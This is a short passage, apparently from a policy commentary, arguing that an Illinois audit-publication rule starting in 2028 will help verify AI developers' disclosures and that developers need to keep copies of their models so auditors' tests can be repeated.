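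Some of the data needed to check the accuracy of AI disclosures should become available from 2028, when Illinois will require frontier developers to publish summaries and redacted copies of their audits. Repeating the auditors' tests would still require the original models, so developers would need to start keeping copies of those models now.
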